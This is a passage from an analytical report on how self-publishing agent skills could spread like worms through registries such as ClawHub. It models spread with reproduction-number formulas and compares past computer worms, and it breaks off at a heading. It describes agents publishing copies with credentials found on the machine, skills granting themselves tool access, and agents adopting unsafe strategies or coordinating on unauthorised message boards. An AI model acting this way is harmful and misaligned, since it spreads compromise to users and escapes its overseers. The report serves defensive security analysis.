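# Could self-publishing agent skills spread like computer worms through shared registries?

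## Agent skills, registries and what makes something a worm

An agent skill is a folder of instructions, often with scripts, that gives an AI agent a new ability. People publish skills in public registries, where other people and their agents can install them. A self-publishing skill makes the agent that installs it publish more copies to the registry, where other agents can install them. Such a skill could in principle spread like a computer worm, but through the registry instead of network connections. How far it would spread depends on who may publish, what an agent does with a skill after installing it, and which login credentials are on the same machine.

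### Skills and the agents that read them

An agent is a language model running in software that lets it use tools, keep files and act over many steps. The model only produces text. The software turns some of that text into actions, such as opening a web page, editing a file or running a command, and returns the results to the model, which then produces the next step. *SoK* (2026), a survey of agent skills, argues that skills are in demand because an agent without stored procedures has to work out its approach afresh for every new task.

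OpenClaw is an open-source agent that went viral in early 2026. Claude Code is a programming agent from the AI company Anthropic. Both read skills in the same format. Anthropic introduced this format in *Equipping agents for the real world with Agent Skills* and released it as an open standard in December 2025. The same skill folder can therefore work in several agents, although Claude Code adds some features that the standard lacks.

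The Agent Skills *Specification* defines a skill as a directory with at least one file, SKILL.md. The file's header gives a name and a short description, and its body can contain whatever the author thinks will help. Scripts, reference documents and templates are optional. At startup, an agent loads only the name and description of each installed skill, which take about 100 tokens per skill (a token is a word or part of a word). When a task seems to match a description, the agent reads all of SKILL.md, and it opens the other files only if the task requires them. In Anthropic's example, a skill for PDF documents, the main file points to separate instructions for filling in forms. The folder also includes a Python script that extracts the form fields, and the agent can run this script without reading it.

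Loading in stages affects how anything could spread through skills. If no task calls for an installed skill, it can sit on a machine for weeks while the agent reads only its description.

### Registries and the authority to publish

A skill registry is a public service where anyone admitted can publish skills and where agents or users can install them. *MalSkills* (2026), a paper on detecting malicious skills, lists ClawHub, skills.sh and SkillsMP among the public ones. ClawHub is the registry for OpenClaw. Xiong and Zhang (2026), in *After the Party*, counted 65,175 skills there in June 2026, nearly twice as many as in March. SkillsMP has over two million, according to *Latent Reuse in Agent Skills* (2026). Many of these skills are derived from others, since authors tend to copy someone else's SKILL.md and edit it, and the registries do not track which skill came from which. A near-duplicate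 of an existing skill would therefore not look unusual.

A listing is one skill as it appears in a registry, with all its versions. According to OpenClaw's *How ClawHub Works*, a ClawHub listing has an owner, a short name, a summary, counts of downloads and stars, and a security status. Nobody can alter a version once it is published, so an author changes a skill by publishing another version under the same listing. A self-publishing skill could therefore appear as a new listing, which would start without users, or as a new version of a listing that already has some.

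Publishing authority means the credentials and permissions that let an agent or its user release something to a registry. On ClawHub, this authority is easy to get. OpenClaw's *ClawHub* describes the registry as open by default, allowing uploads from anyone whose account on GitHub, the code-hosting site, is old enough to pass a check. An earlier copy of OpenClaw's documentation listed a minimum age of one week, intended to slow abuse without shutting out honest contributors.

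Publishing a skill on ClawHub requires a logged-in account, and the command-line tool for publishing stores the login token on the user's machine. People who maintain many skills can release all new and changed ones together, or have an automated GitHub workflow do it, so a release need not wait for a person to click a button. Users who only install skills need neither the separate publishing tool nor a login, because OpenClaw's built-in commands can search for, install and update skills. How far a self-publishing skill could spread therefore depends partly on the share of users who have both.

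Claude Code loads skills from a user's own folders and also installs them inside plug-ins, which are bundles of extensions that Anthropic and others offer through marketplaces. A marketplace is a catalogue, usually a code repository, that the user adds to the program. The right to publish there is the right to change a repository that other people have added.

### What happens on installation

Installing a skill mostly means copying files. According to OpenClaw's *Skills*, OpenClaw puts the skill's folder in one agent's workspace or, if the user prefers, in a directory that all agents on the machine can see, and it records the source so that later updates come from the same listing. Claude Code automatically updates plug-ins from most of Anthropic's official marketplaces, but users have to turn on automatic updates for third-party and community marketplaces.

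Package managers for ordinary software have often run a package's own installer script during installation. *Carried-Over and Agent-Native Threats in the Supply Chain of LLM Agent Skills* (2026) points out that skills differ because the software around the model does not run a skill's installer automatically, but the model reads SKILL.md every time it uses the skill. The first use is therefore the moment to watch, because that is when the agent reads the instructions and begins to act on them.

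Any commands the agent then issues run on the user's machine with the user's privileges. Kapner (2026), in *Securing Claude Code plug-ins*, says that third-party code in plug-ins gets full access to the terminal, local files and environment variables, where programs often keep passwords and access tokens. That is the most access such code can have, and many installations allow less. According to Anthropic, Claude Code in its Manual mode starts with read-only permission and asks the user before it edits files or runs commands that could change the system. But a skill's header can list tools that the agent may use without asking during the turn in which it invokes the skill. Anthropic's *Extend Claude with skills* warns that "a skill can grant itself broad tool access" in this way and advises people to review that list in any skill that comes with a repository.

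OpenClaw's developers tell users to treat third-party skills as untrusted code and to prefer a sandbox, a closed-off environment with limited access, for risky tools. When a user gives OpenClaw a password or key for a particular skill, the program passes it to the main process for that turn and keeps it out of the sandbox. Xiong and Zhang make the general point that identical skill text can have different powers on different hosts. A skill might be able to publish from one machine and be harmless on another, so any estimate of spread has to average over both kinds of machine.

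The other major difference from an ordinary package is language. A software library does something only when its code runs, but a skill can also act through written instructions to the agent. *MalSkills* describes an installed skill as influencing the agent's decisions rather than running as an isolated program; the agent then reads files, runs commands and sends network requests. Xiong and Zhang say that a skill carries little or no executable code, while *Latent Reuse in Agent Skills* reports code in 78% of skills. That figure includes snippets embedded in the text of SKILL.md, such as single shell commands, which makes the two descriptions easier to reconcile.

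A worm written in plain language may evade conventional scanners, because a polite request to release a file doesn't resemble the harmful code they search for. The same request can work in any agent that can interpret it. But it is less reliable than code, which runs more or less the same way each time, because a model may overlook, misread or refuse an instruction.

### Trojans, viruses and worms

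A trojan is a harmful program that people install because it looks useful, and it does not copy itself. A virus copies itself into other programs or documents and spreads when people run or share them. A worm is a program or text that copies itself from host to host without its author acting again. A host is any machine, or in this report any agent, that can carry the infection.

Stricter definitions require a worm to spread without help from users, which would exclude a skill that somebody has to install. But email worms that needed the recipient to open an attachment have long been called worms, and for calculating spread, all that matters is whether the author has to keep working. The line between worms and viruses is also blurred. A skill that wrote itself into the user's other skills and waited for the user to release them would behave like a virus, but it could spread just as a worm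 does if every release led to more such releases.

Most known malicious skills are trojans, which pose as helpful tools and then steal credentials or install other malware. *Towards a Risk Assessment of Malicious Skill Files in Coding Agents* (Yang, Fu and colleagues, 2026) cites a survey that confirmed 157 malicious skills among 98,380. *OpenClaw Ecosystem Security Report* (Chen, Liao and colleagues, 2026) discusses campaigns such as ClawHavoc, in which malicious skills came in waves. If the attackers upload every skill themselves, a wave grows only while they keep uploading, even though it can look like contagion. The report also uses the word "propagation" for the promotion of skills on social sites, which is not self-copying either. The evidence for that promotion is thin, because Chen and colleagues could tie only 46 of 1,884 promotion events to a particular skill with high confidence.

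*AgentWorm* (2026) describes an attack that comes closer to a self-publishing skill. In one variant, the attacker publishes a malicious skill on ClawHub, and each infected agent recommends it to newcomers in a shared chat channel, who install it and recommend it to others. The attack is a worm because it spreads without further action by the attacker. However, the skill does not publish itself, since infected agents pass on only the recommendation and every victim installs from the same listing. Moderators could stop it from reaching new agents by removing that listing. With a self-publishing skill, they would have to find many listings under the accounts of many innocent owners.

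### The loop a self-publishing skill has to close

To keep itself going through a registry, a skill needs five things to happen in order:

1. Somebody publishes it, and it survives the registry's checks. ClawHub may remove a release from search and installation if its scanners or moderators object.
2. A user or an agent installs it, or receives it as an update to a skill already on the machine.
3. The agent reads the instructions and follows them.
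4. The agent finds publishing authority within reach, for instance because its user is logged in to the registry.
5. The agent publishes a copy, as a new listing or as a new version of an old one, and other agents can now install that copy.

A malicious skill that completes only the first three steps is a trojan, whatever damage it does. To be a worm, it must also complete the last two, which these agents don't perform in normal operation. An OpenClaw agent can write and revise its own skills, but they stay with that agent until somebody publishes them. Claude Code downloads skills from a user's Anthropic account and never uploads any. Anthropic hopes that agents will eventually create, edit and evaluate skills by themselves, so the ability to write skills is likely to become common, but that ability doesn't include permission to publish them.

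That separation depends on how well the agent is kept out of its user's accounts. If an agent runs commands with the user's full privileges, and the user can publish without a further check, the agent can publish too. The Shai-Hulud worm of 2025 spread among ordinary software packages in an equivalent way, by publishing with credentials it found on developers' machines.

### The reproduction number in words

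A skill can complete the loop once without causing an epidemic. Whether it keeps spreading depends on what epidemiologists call the reproduction number, R, which is the average number of hosts that one infected host infects over its whole infectious life. An outbreak dies out if R is below one and can grow if R is above one, though bad luck may still end it while it is small. If each infected agent infects two others, for example, one case leads to two, then four, then eight, and the tenth generation has 1,024 new cases. If every two infected agents infect only one more on average, an outbreak that starts with 100 infected agents adds about 50, then 25, then 12, and ends with about 200 in all.

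The basic reproduction number, R0, is the average number of hosts that one infected host infects when all the others are susceptible. The effective reproduction number, R, is the same average under present conditions, when some hosts are already infected, immune or protected.

R differs from the number of victims. A trojan that 10,000 agents install from one popular listing has an R of zero, because none of those agents infects another. A worm that began on three machines with an R of two would have infected more than 10,000 by the eleventh generation. How long that takes depends on the generation time, the interval between one host's infection and the infections it causes, which might be an hour or a month.

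In a registry, the infection spreads through a listing only until somebody removes it. Suppose that each infected agent publishes one listing, and that each listing produces one new publishing agent every two days. If moderators remove listings after one day, R, the average number of new publishing agents that each one produces, is about one half. If they take four days, R is about two, even though the skill, agents and users are the same. Whether self-publishing skills in general can spread like worms therefore depends on whether their listings produce new publishing agents often enough, and fast enough relative to removal, for R to exceed one.

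## A reproduction number for a skill registry

The simplest model of a worm covers hosts that infect one another and never recover. Suppose that N agents can catch the worm, that I of them have it, and that each infected agent would infect β others per day if all the others were susceptible. As the worm spreads, a share I/N of its attempts land on agents that already have it, so the number of infected agents grows at the rate

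dI/dt = β × I × (1 − I/N).

The solution is the logistic curve, which rises almost exponentially at first and flattens as susceptible agents run out. With 40,000 agents, one of them infected at the start, and β equal to one, about 400 agents are infected after six days and half of all agents after 10.6 days. Infections rise from 10% to 90% of agents in 4.4 days.

This model suits a worm that spreads faster than anyone can respond. It can't represent a worm that dies out, because at any β above zero the worm eventually infects every agent, however slowly. The model has a threshold for spread only if infected agents can recover.

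### Recovery and the threshold

Let γ be the rate at which infected agents recover, so that an infection lasts 1/γ days on average. In the SIR model (susceptible, infected, removed), agents that recover become immune. In the SIS model (susceptible, infected, susceptible), they can catch the worm again at once. In both, with S for the number of susceptible agents, the number of infected agents changes at the rate

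dI/dt = β × I × S/N − γ × I.

Early in an outbreak nearly all agents are susceptible, so S/N is close to one and the worm grows only if β exceeds γ. The ratio β/γ is R0, the number of infections per day multiplied by the number of days they continue, so the threshold in both models is R0 = 1.

With an R0 of two, an SIR outbreak ends after infecting about 80% of agents. In an SIS outbreak, the infected share instead levels off at 1 − 1/R0, or half of all agents, where new infections balance recoveries.

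The right model for skills depends on the clean-up. If a user deletes an infected skill and changes the login token, the agent has recovered but can install another infected copy the next day, as in SIS. A patch or an enforced sandbox would make it immune, as in SIR. *Reliability-Contagion Feasibility in LLM Multi-Agent Networks* (Niu, Shu and Zhao, 2026) models a case in between, where an agent that has checked a false claim stays protected only while it retains the correction. If agents gain protection at a rate v and lose it at a rate ω, the share susceptible before an outbreak is ω/(v + ω).

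*AgentWorm* uses the SIS model for its projection because operators sometimes reset an infected agent's configuration. With 40,000 OpenClaw agents that each contact five others per interaction cycle, the projected share of infected agents settles at 95–97% if operators clean 5% of infected agents per cycle, and at 37–58% if they clean half. The success rates used in the projection come from experiments, but the projected levels also depend on the five contacts per cycle, which are an assumption.

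### Infection that alternates between agents and listings

In a registry, infection passes from agents to listings and then to other agents, much as malaria passes from people to mosquitoes and back. The standard theory of malaria is named after Ronald Ross and George Macdonald, although *Ross, Macdonald, and a Theory for the Dynamics and Control* traces it to several mathematicians and scientists over 70 years. *Comparing metapopulation dynamics of infectious diseases under different models of human movement* describes the Ross–Macdonald model as similar to an SIS model with a mosquito population added.

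The version in *Leading indicators of mosquito-borne disease elimination* has one equation for infectious people and one for infectious mosquitoes, and each number feeds the growth of the other. The same structure works for a registry. If L is the number of infected listings, r the number of listings that an average infected agent infects per day, and T the average listing lifetime, then

dL/dt = r × I − L/T,

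dI/dt = λ × c × L × S/N − γ × I.

The malaria model holds the number of mosquitoes constant, which limits how many can be infected. Agents can create new listings, so the equation for L has no such limit.

An infected agent remains infected for 1/γ days and infects r/γ listings in that time. It is more useful to split this number into the chance that the agent publishes at all and the number of listings it infects if it does. The reproduction number for a registry is then

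R = a × m × λ × T × c,

where

- a is the chance that an infected agent has publishing authority and uses it;
- m is the number of listings that such an agent infects, as new listings or as new versions of old ones;
- λ is the number of times per day that susceptible agents install from one infected listing;
- T is the listing lifetime in days;
- c is conversion, the chance that an installing agent takes up the instructions and would publish if it had the authority.

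The last definition excludes publishing authority because a already accounts for it, and the product would otherwise count it twice. Cleaning an infected agent lowers R only if it happens before the agent has finished publishing, since the listings it leaves behind keep infecting others. As more agents become infected or immune, λ falls, and the reproduction number drops from R0 to the effective R.

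R covers one full cycle, from agent to listing to agent. Malaria researchers count the same way. *Recasting the theory of mosquito-borne pathogen transmission dynamics and control* defines R0 as the expected number of host-to-host transmissions after one complete life cycle of the pathogen.

Macdonald's formula for malaria, which *Does reservoir host mortality enhance transmission of West Nile virus?* sets out factor by factor, squares the rate at which mosquitoes bite, because a mosquito has to bite once to pick up the infection and again to pass it on. Halving the biting rate therefore cuts R0 to a quarter. A safeguard in a skill registry could have the same effect if it acted at two points. If a model refused half of all suspicious instructions when it first read a skill, and half of the remaining ones before publishing, both c and a would halve and R would fall to a quarter.

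Mosquito survival also enters the calculation twice, since the insect must outlive the parasite's incubation and then live on to bite. A release hold on new versions works like incubation. Suppose moderators find infected listings at a constant rate, so that the average listing lasts two days. If nobody could install a version until two days after publication, only 37% of infected versions would survive the wait, and an R of two would drop to 0.74.

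### A worked example

Suppose, for illustration, that 5% of infected agents publish (a = 0.05) and each agent that publishes infects four listings (m = 4). Susceptible agents install from each infected listing ten times a day (λ = 10), moderators remove the listing after two days (T = 2), and half of the agents that install from it become infected (c = 0.5). An infected agent then infects 0.2 listings on average, and each of those listings infects ten agents, so R = 0.2 × 10 = 2.

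| Change | Listings infected per infected agent | Agents infected per listing | R |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 0.2 | 10 | 2 |
| a halved to 0.025 | 0.1 | 10 | 1 |
| m halved to 2 | 0.1 | 10 | 1 |
| λ halved to 5 per day | 0.2 | 5 | 1 |
| T halved to 1 day | 0.2 | 5 | 1 |
| c halved to 0.25 | 0.2 | 5 | 1 |

Because R is a product, halving any one factor lowers R from two to one, and halving any two lowers it to one half. A registry can therefore work on whichever factor is easiest to change.

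The effects on speed differ, though, because a listing's early installs contribute most to fast growth. Cutting off its later installs therefore slows an outbreak less than the drop in R suggests. If agents publish as soon as they install, shortening the listing lifetime from four days to two cuts R from four to two but lengthens the early doubling time only from about 17 hours to about 21. Both outbreaks would grow more slowly if agents left a new skill unused for days.

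R is also hard to estimate because it is the product of five factors. If each could be too high or too low by a factor of two, R could lie between 0.06 and 64. Independent errors would partly cancel, but a typical range would still run from about 0.4 to 9, which is too wide to determine whether a worm would spread or die out.

The factors may also depend on each other. Doubling m doubles R only if λ stays the same. That is plausible when an agent infects existing listings that have their own users. But near-duplicate new listings compete for the same searches, so four of them may attract hardly more installs than one. Niu and colleagues derive both cases for messages between agents. R rises with the number of links if each additional link adds a fixed amount of exposure, but doesn't change if a sender divides a fixed total among its links.

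### Publishing authority and popularity

Multiplying averages is reliable only if the factors vary independently. Publishing authority and popularity probably don't vary independently, since people who maintain widely used skills are more likely to be logged in to the registry and to have automated their releases.

For example, suppose that 90% of agents belong to casual users and 10% to maintainers. A casual user's agent publishes with probability 0.02 and reaches listings that get five installs a day. A maintainer's agent publishes with probability 0.32 and reaches listings that get 55. The averages across all agents are still a = 0.05 and λ = 10, and the other factors keep their values from the worked example. But the average of a × λ is now 1.85 instead of 0.5, so R is 7.4 instead of 2, and nearly all of it comes from maintainers' agents.

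The association could also be negative. If maintainers had to confirm each release on a separate device, their agents might be unable to publish. If a is zero for maintainers and about 0.056 for everyone else, it still averages 0.05, but R is one because the worm reaches only the less popular listings. The same two averages are therefore compatible with an R of 7.4 and with an R at the threshold. Estimating R requires the installs per listing for the listings that infected agents can publish to, which may be far from the registry's overall average.

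### Why a worm with R above one can still die out

R is an average, so a worm that starts on one machine may die out by chance. A branching process describes this early stage, when the worm has not yet used up many of the susceptible agents. Each infected agent independently infects a random number of others, called its offspring. Let q be the chance that a chain of infections starting from one agent dies out. The chain dies out only if the chains started by all of that agent's offspring die out too. If the agent has n offspring, this happens with probability qⁿ, and averaging over n gives an equation for q.

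If offspring follow a Poisson distribution, the usual one for many independent chances of a rare event, the equation is

q = e^(−R × (1 − q)).

With R = 2, starting from q = 0 and feeding each result back into the equation gives 0.135, 0.177, 0.193, 0.199 and 0.202, converging on the solution, 0.203. The intermediate values are the chances that the chain has ended by the first generation, the second and so on. A worm with R = 2 therefore dies out about 20% of the time, usually within a few generations.

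A Poisson distribution leaves out superspreading. Epidemiologists usually represent that with a negative binomial distribution, which has an extra parameter k, the dispersion. The smaller k is, the more unequal the numbers of offspring are. The equation becomes

q = (1 + (R/k) × (1 − q))^(−k).

For R = 2 and k = 0.1, the equation is q = (1 + 20 × (1 − q))^(−0.1). The same procedure gives 0.738, 0.833, 0.863 and 0.877 and settles at 0.890. As a check, substituting 0.89 into the right-hand side gives 3.2^(−0.1), which is 0.89. A single introduction of this worm therefore dies out 89% of the time, although its R is also 2.

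| Offspring distribution, R = 2 | Infected agents that infect nobody | Chance that one introduction dies out |
|---|---|---|
| Poisson | 14% | 20% |
| Negative binomial, k = 1 | 33% | 50% |
| Negative binomial, k = 0.1 | 74% | 89% |

Such dispersion is plausible. *Share-Borne AI Virus* (2026) simulated attacks passing between assistants through shared files and found a k of 0.79 across its runs. It cites estimates of k between roughly 0.1 and 0.6 for SARS and COVID-19.

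In the worked example, spread through the registry is even more uneven. 95% of infected agents never publish and infect nobody, while the other 5% infect an average of 40 agents each. If the number of agents infected by each publishing agent follows a Poisson distribution, a chain that starts from one randomly chosen infected agent dies out 96% of the time. But an attacker can choose a starting point that gives the chain a better chance of surviving. A chain that starts from one infected listing dies out 67% of the time, and one that starts from a publishing agent, which has four listings, dies out 20% of the time.

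Simulations by Niu and colleagues show that spread can fail early in a small network. They introduced an error into networks of 32 agents and counted an outbreak when it reached at least seven of them. In one setting where R was 1.20, 19.6% of 500 runs became outbreaks. The branching formula gives 17% with k = 1, which suits the random variation in infection duration that they assumed.

A few failed worms would therefore be weak evidence that R is below one. With R = 2 and k = 0.1, five independent introductions would all fail 56% of the time. An attacker who kept trying would probably succeed, since 20 introductions would all fail only 10% of the time.

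When R is below 1, every chain of infections dies out, but it may infect a fair number of agents first. The expected total, counting the first agent, is 1/(1 − R), which is 10 for an R of 0.9 and 100 for an R of 0.99. An attacker who keeps adding new infections could therefore do lasting damage with a worm that can't sustain itself.

### Several kinds of host

When hosts differ, a next-generation matrix can replace the single average. Each entry is the expected number of hosts of one type that an infected host of a given type infects over its infectious life. Multiplying the matrix by the current number of infected hosts of each type gives the expected numbers in the next generation. After a few generations, the mix of infected hosts settles and their total changes by a constant factor each generation. This factor is the matrix's largest eigenvalue, or spectral radius, and serves as R for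 the whole population.

In the earlier case where maintainers have the popular listings, an infected casual agent infects 0.4 others on average and an infected maintainer's agent infects 70.4. If maintainers receive a tenth of the new infections, R is 0.9 × 0.4 + 0.1 × 70.4, or 7.4 as before. If they install more skills than other people and receive a fifth, R rises to 14.4. R therefore also depends on the shape of the network, meaning who installs from whom.

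Agents and listings can also be modeled as two kinds of host. In the worked example, the matrix then has entries of 0.2 (listings per agent) and 10 (agents per listing), with zeros elsewhere, and its spectral radius is √2, or about 1.41. This is the growth per half circuit, and squaring it gives the R of 2 for the full circuit. Both measures have a threshold of 1, but their values differ, so comparisons between published figures have to account for which measure each one uses.

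Two papers from 2026 apply such matrices to fleets of agents. *Compositional Threat Analysis of Latent Compromise in LLM Agent Systems* (Matsuoka, 2026) examines an "Order 66" scenario, named after the order in Star Wars, in which many agents carry a dormant harmful rule that a later message activates. Matsuoka breaks each entry of the matrix into five factors: the contact rate, the active lifetime of an infected agent, and the probabilities of delivery, success and persistence. In the registry formula, λ is a contact rate, T is a lifetime, and c combines success with enough persistence for the agent to publish.

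Matsuoka's worked example has networked agents, which can write to shared files and send messages, and more isolated agents that still read some of what the others produce.

| One infected agent of this kind | New networked cases | New isolated cases |
|---|---|---|
| Networked | 0.75 | 0.40 |
| Isolated | 0.55 | 0.45 |

Neither kind could sustain an outbreak alone, since 0.75 and 0.45 are both below one. But networked and isolated agents also infect each other, and this feedback raises the spectral radius to 1.092. In Matsuoka's model, stricter limits on messages and imports, protected configuration and faster removal lower all four entries and reduce the spectral radius to 0.381. A registry that tested each kind of agent separately could miss a similar loop, for instance between personal assistants and the automated systems that publish software.

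Matsuoka states that the numbers in this example are synthetic. The threshold assumes that infected agents act independently, conditions stay roughly constant and susceptible agents remain plentiful. Real fleets break these assumptions because many agents share one model or one set of credentials, and defenders react. The matrix also omits infections that arrive from outside, such as a compromised release that many agents install together. Matsuoka found no public case of the complete scenario up to 5 August 2026.

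*Collective Loss of Control in LLM Agent Systems* (Wu, Ying and colleagues, 2026) starts from reports that OpenAI agents had coordinated through unauthorised message boards. It proposes that one agent occasionally finds an unsafe strategy by accident and that others adopt it from what they read. To get each entry in its matrix, the paper divides the rate at which a misbehaving agent passes on its state by the rate at which that agent recovers or is contained, then multiplies by the chance that the recipient adopts the strategy. For identical agents this reduces to R0 = d × q, where d is the expected number of handoffs over the whole episode and q is the chance of adoption (not the extinction chance called q above).

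To test adoption, Wu and colleagues built 20 scenarios in which an agent could take a prohibited action. They had a modified model begin each task unsafely, stopped it just before the harmful step, and let another agent continue. Across the four models tested in the main format, agents carried out the harmful action in 40–95% of scenarios, compared with 0–5% when given an ordinary task. Adoption depended heavily on receiving the complete plan. One DeepSeek model never took the harmful action when it received a quarter, half or three quarters of the material, but took it in 85% of scenarios when the pending harmful step was included. If skills behave similarly, copies that lose a crucial part would convert few agents.

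These percentages are not reproduction numbers. If the true chance of adoption were 40%, a misbehaving agent would need more than 2.5 handoffs over its lifetime for R0 to exceed one; at 95%, it would need slightly more than one. Wu and colleagues did not measure how often agents hand over their state in practice or how quickly they recover, and they write that R0 can't be inferred from harm in a single step. Their experiment measured harmful actions but did not test whether recipients would pass the strategy on, and it ran each scenario only once per model and condition.

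### Three quantities called R0

Papers on worms among agents use R0 for at least three different quantities, which can be compared using a hypothetical worm. Each infected agent contacts two others per cycle and has a 0.1 chance of infecting each, and operators clean 10% of infected agents per cycle.

| Quantity | Calculation | Value | The worm grows if the value exceeds |
|---|---|---|---|
| Contacts times success rate | 2 × 0.1 | 0.2 per cycle | 0.1, the share cleaned per cycle |
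| Growth per cycle | 1 + 0.2 − 0.1 | 1.1 | 1 |
| Lifetime reproduction number | 0.2 / 0.1 | 2 | 1 |

All three values describe the same worm, which grows by 10% per cycle. Someone who mistook the 0.2 for a reproduction number would conclude that the worm was dying out.

*Collective Hallucination in Multi-Agent LLMs* (Jamshidi, 2026) reports an R0 that is closest to growth per cycle. It covers false claims in a group of six agents that read one another's answers over five rounds. For each agent, Jamshidi adds up the probabilities of adopting a claim from each of the others in one round, then averages the sums. A defence that checks claims and isolates unreliable agents lowered R0 from 1.08 to 0.81. However, an average over agents can be below 1 while a claim keeps spreading. If half the agents each caused 1.2 new cases among their own kind and the other half each caused only 0.2 among theirs,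 the average would be 0.7, but the claim would keep spreading in the first half. Jamshidi also gives the formal condition for stability in terms of the spectral radius.

*AgentWorm* labels its curves with the number of contacts multiplied by the success rate, which ranges from 2.00 to 4.20 per cycle depending on the model. It also gives a ratio of growth to recovery, which is 21 to 32 when operators clean 5% of infected agents per cycle. This ratio is much higher because it covers the full duration of an infection, about 20 cycles on average. A per-cycle value above one guarantees an outbreak only if clean-up is slow enough, although *AgentWorm* states that any R0 above one guarantees an outbreak. By the paper's formulas, the worm with a value of 2.00 would die out if operators cleaned more than two thirds of infected agents per cycle.

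Wu et al. and Matsuoka use lifetime reproduction numbers. The registry formula does too, because m and T cover everything an infected agent publishes and the whole time it stays available. *Share-Borne AI Virus* counts how many others each infected assistant infected, which approximates a lifetime number, though its simulations ended while some assistants could still spread the attack. A per-cycle figure can't go into the registry formula, or be compared with a threshold of one, without an estimate of how many cycles an infection lasts.

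## How fast earlier computer worms spread, and what set their speed

Whether a worm grows depends on R, but how long defenders have to respond depends on how quickly one infection leads to the next. Code Red in 2001 and Slammer in 2003 both attacked Microsoft server software at random addresses, but Code Red infections took about half an hour to double, while Slammer infections took seconds. The Samy worm of 2005 spread only when somebody viewed a web page, yet it still doubled about every hour.

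*A Taxonomy of Computer Worms* (Weaver, Paxson and colleagues, 2003) describes how a worm spreads in terms of its target discovery, carrier and activation. Target discovery is how the worm finds hosts. It can scan addresses, work through a list that its author prepared, query a server that lists suitable machines, or search an infected machine for the addresses of others. A passive worm instead waits for victims to contact it. The carrier is how the copy travels. The worm may transmit itself, fetch its main part over a second connection, or travel inside ordinary traffic.

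A worm's speed depends heavily on activation, which is whatever starts the copy on a new host. The slowest worms need a person to open them. Worms that start when a person does something unrelated, such as logging in, are somewhat faster, and those that start when a scheduled process runs, such as an automatic updater, are faster still. The fastest start themselves by exploiting a flaw in software that is always running.

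A worm can combine several of these methods. Nimda, which appeared in September 2001, spread in at least five ways, according to Staniford, Paxson and Weaver's *How to 0wn the Internet in Your Spare Time*. It could enter an organization as an email attachment, which many firewalls let through, and then attack internal web servers.

### The Morris worm

Robert Morris released his worm at 18:00 on 2 November 1988, and at 00:34 the next morning a Harvard programmer posted a warning that a virus might be loose on the Internet. The worm exploited flaws in Berkeley versions of the Unix operating system and started itself on each new machine. It found targets in the lists of other computers that machines kept for their own use. Weaver and colleagues note that trying addresses at random would have been ineffective then, because so few addresses belonged to a computer.

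Seeley's *A Tour of the Worm* reports that the 1988 Morris worm crossed the United States within hours and infected "hundreds or thousands of computers". Spafford's *The Internet Worm Incident* puts the total in the thousands. Neither figure is a precise count, and there is no reliable estimate of how long infections took to double. Administrators ended the outbreak by disconnecting machines and closing the flaws, but the disruption lasted for days.

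### Code Red

Code Red infected computers running Microsoft's IIS web server through a flaw that had been public since 18 June 2001. Microsoft released a patch on 26 June, more than two weeks before the worm appeared. Each infected machine tried random addresses, and the worm started itself on any vulnerable server it reached.

The first version of Code Red had a bug: its random-number generator always started from the same value, so every infected machine tried the same addresses, most of which were already infected or could not be infected. It spread slowly and did little damage. A second version, with the bug corrected, appeared on 19 July. Moore, Shannon and claffy, in *Code-Red*, counted more than 359,000 infected addresses in under 14 hours, with a peak of over 2,000 new ones per minute. Both versions used the same flaw and the same trigger, so nearly all of the difference in speed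 came from target discovery. A self-publishing skill could be slowed in the same way if all its copies appeared in the same searches and reached the same few users.

Staniford and colleagues fitted the logistic model to the second version's scanning traffic and found a growth constant K of 1.8 per hour. K is the β of the previous section, so early on, each infected server infected about 1.8 others per hour. Moore and colleagues plotted their own counts against the same model with a K of 1.6.

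For a scanning worm, K is the number of addresses an infected machine tries per hour multiplied by the share of addresses that are vulnerable. *The Spread of the Sapphire/Slammer SQL Worm*, a set of slides, gives Code Red's rate as about six scans per second. With 359,000 vulnerable servers among 4.3 billion possible addresses, K would be 1.8 infections per hour, the same as the fitted value. The agreement may be partly luck, since Moore and colleagues observed about 11 probes per second, which would give 3.3.

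The outbreak ended at midnight UTC because the worm's code stopped it from spreading after the 19th of the month. By then it had found most of the servers it could reach. A few machines with wrong clocks kept spreading it, and it returned on 1 August with a K of about 0.7. Staniford and colleagues inferred that slightly more than half of the vulnerable servers had been fixed. But Moore and colleagues counted about 275,000 infected addresses by the end of that day, 77% of the July total, so fixed servers can explain only part of the slowdown.

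Restarting a computer removed Code Red from memory but left the flaw open, so until the computer was patched the worm could infect it again, as in an SIS (susceptible-infected-susceptible) infection. On 19 July, so many machines were scanning that the worm infected some computers while their owners were installing the patch.

CodeRedII, an unrelated worm that used the same flaw, began to spread on 4 August. After infecting a machine it lay dormant for a day, then restarted the machine and began scanning. Moore and colleagues point out that this delay did not keep the worm small. The delay also helped to hide the worm, because anyone who noticed the scanning and checked the logs from around that time would find nothing unusual. A skill that an agent first reads days after installing it would be hard to trace for the same reason, even if its author had not planned a delay.

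### Slammer

Slammer, also called Sapphire, began to spread shortly before 05:30 UTC on 25 January 2003. It infected computers running Microsoft's SQL Server database or a related product. Microsoft had released a patch six months earlier. Like Code Red, the worm scanned random addresses and ran without anyone starting it. *The Spread of the Sapphire/Slammer Worm* (Moore, Paxson and colleagues, 2003) estimates that each infected machine initially infected seven others per minute, give or take one, and that the number of infected machines doubled every 8.5 seconds. The worm reached more than 90% of vulnerable machines within ten minutes.

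Slammer spread faster than Code Red because it didn't have to wait for replies. Code Red had to open a connection to each address and wait for a reply or a time-out, so its scanning threads spent most of their time idle. Slammer fitted into a single packet of 404 bytes, a tenth of the size of Code Red, and needed no reply. Moore, Paxson and colleagues (2003) explain in *Inside the Slammer Worm* that connection delays therefore limited Code Red's speed, while the bandwidth of infected machines limited Slammer's. In the early phase, a machine infected with Slammer sent about 4,000 scans per second on average, and the fastest one observed sent 26,000.

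After about three minutes, Slammer was making over 55 million scans per second, and its growth slowed because its own traffic was filling the networks. Many sites began to block that traffic within an hour. This relieved the networks but did not limit the number of infections, because almost every susceptible machine already had the worm. Moore and colleagues saw 74,856 infected addresses in the first half hour. The true number was higher, because errors in Slammer's random-number generator kept some infected machines from scanning the addresses the researchers were watching.

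Slammer was also fast enough to threaten software with few users. Before it, populations below about 20,000 machines had seemed fairly safe, because a random scan would rarely hit one. Moore and colleagues calculated that a worm like Slammer could infect a population of that size in under an hour. Agents are a tiny fraction of all machines on the Internet, but a skill worm doesn't have to scan for them, because the ones that use skills come to the registry themselves.

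### Email worms and Samy

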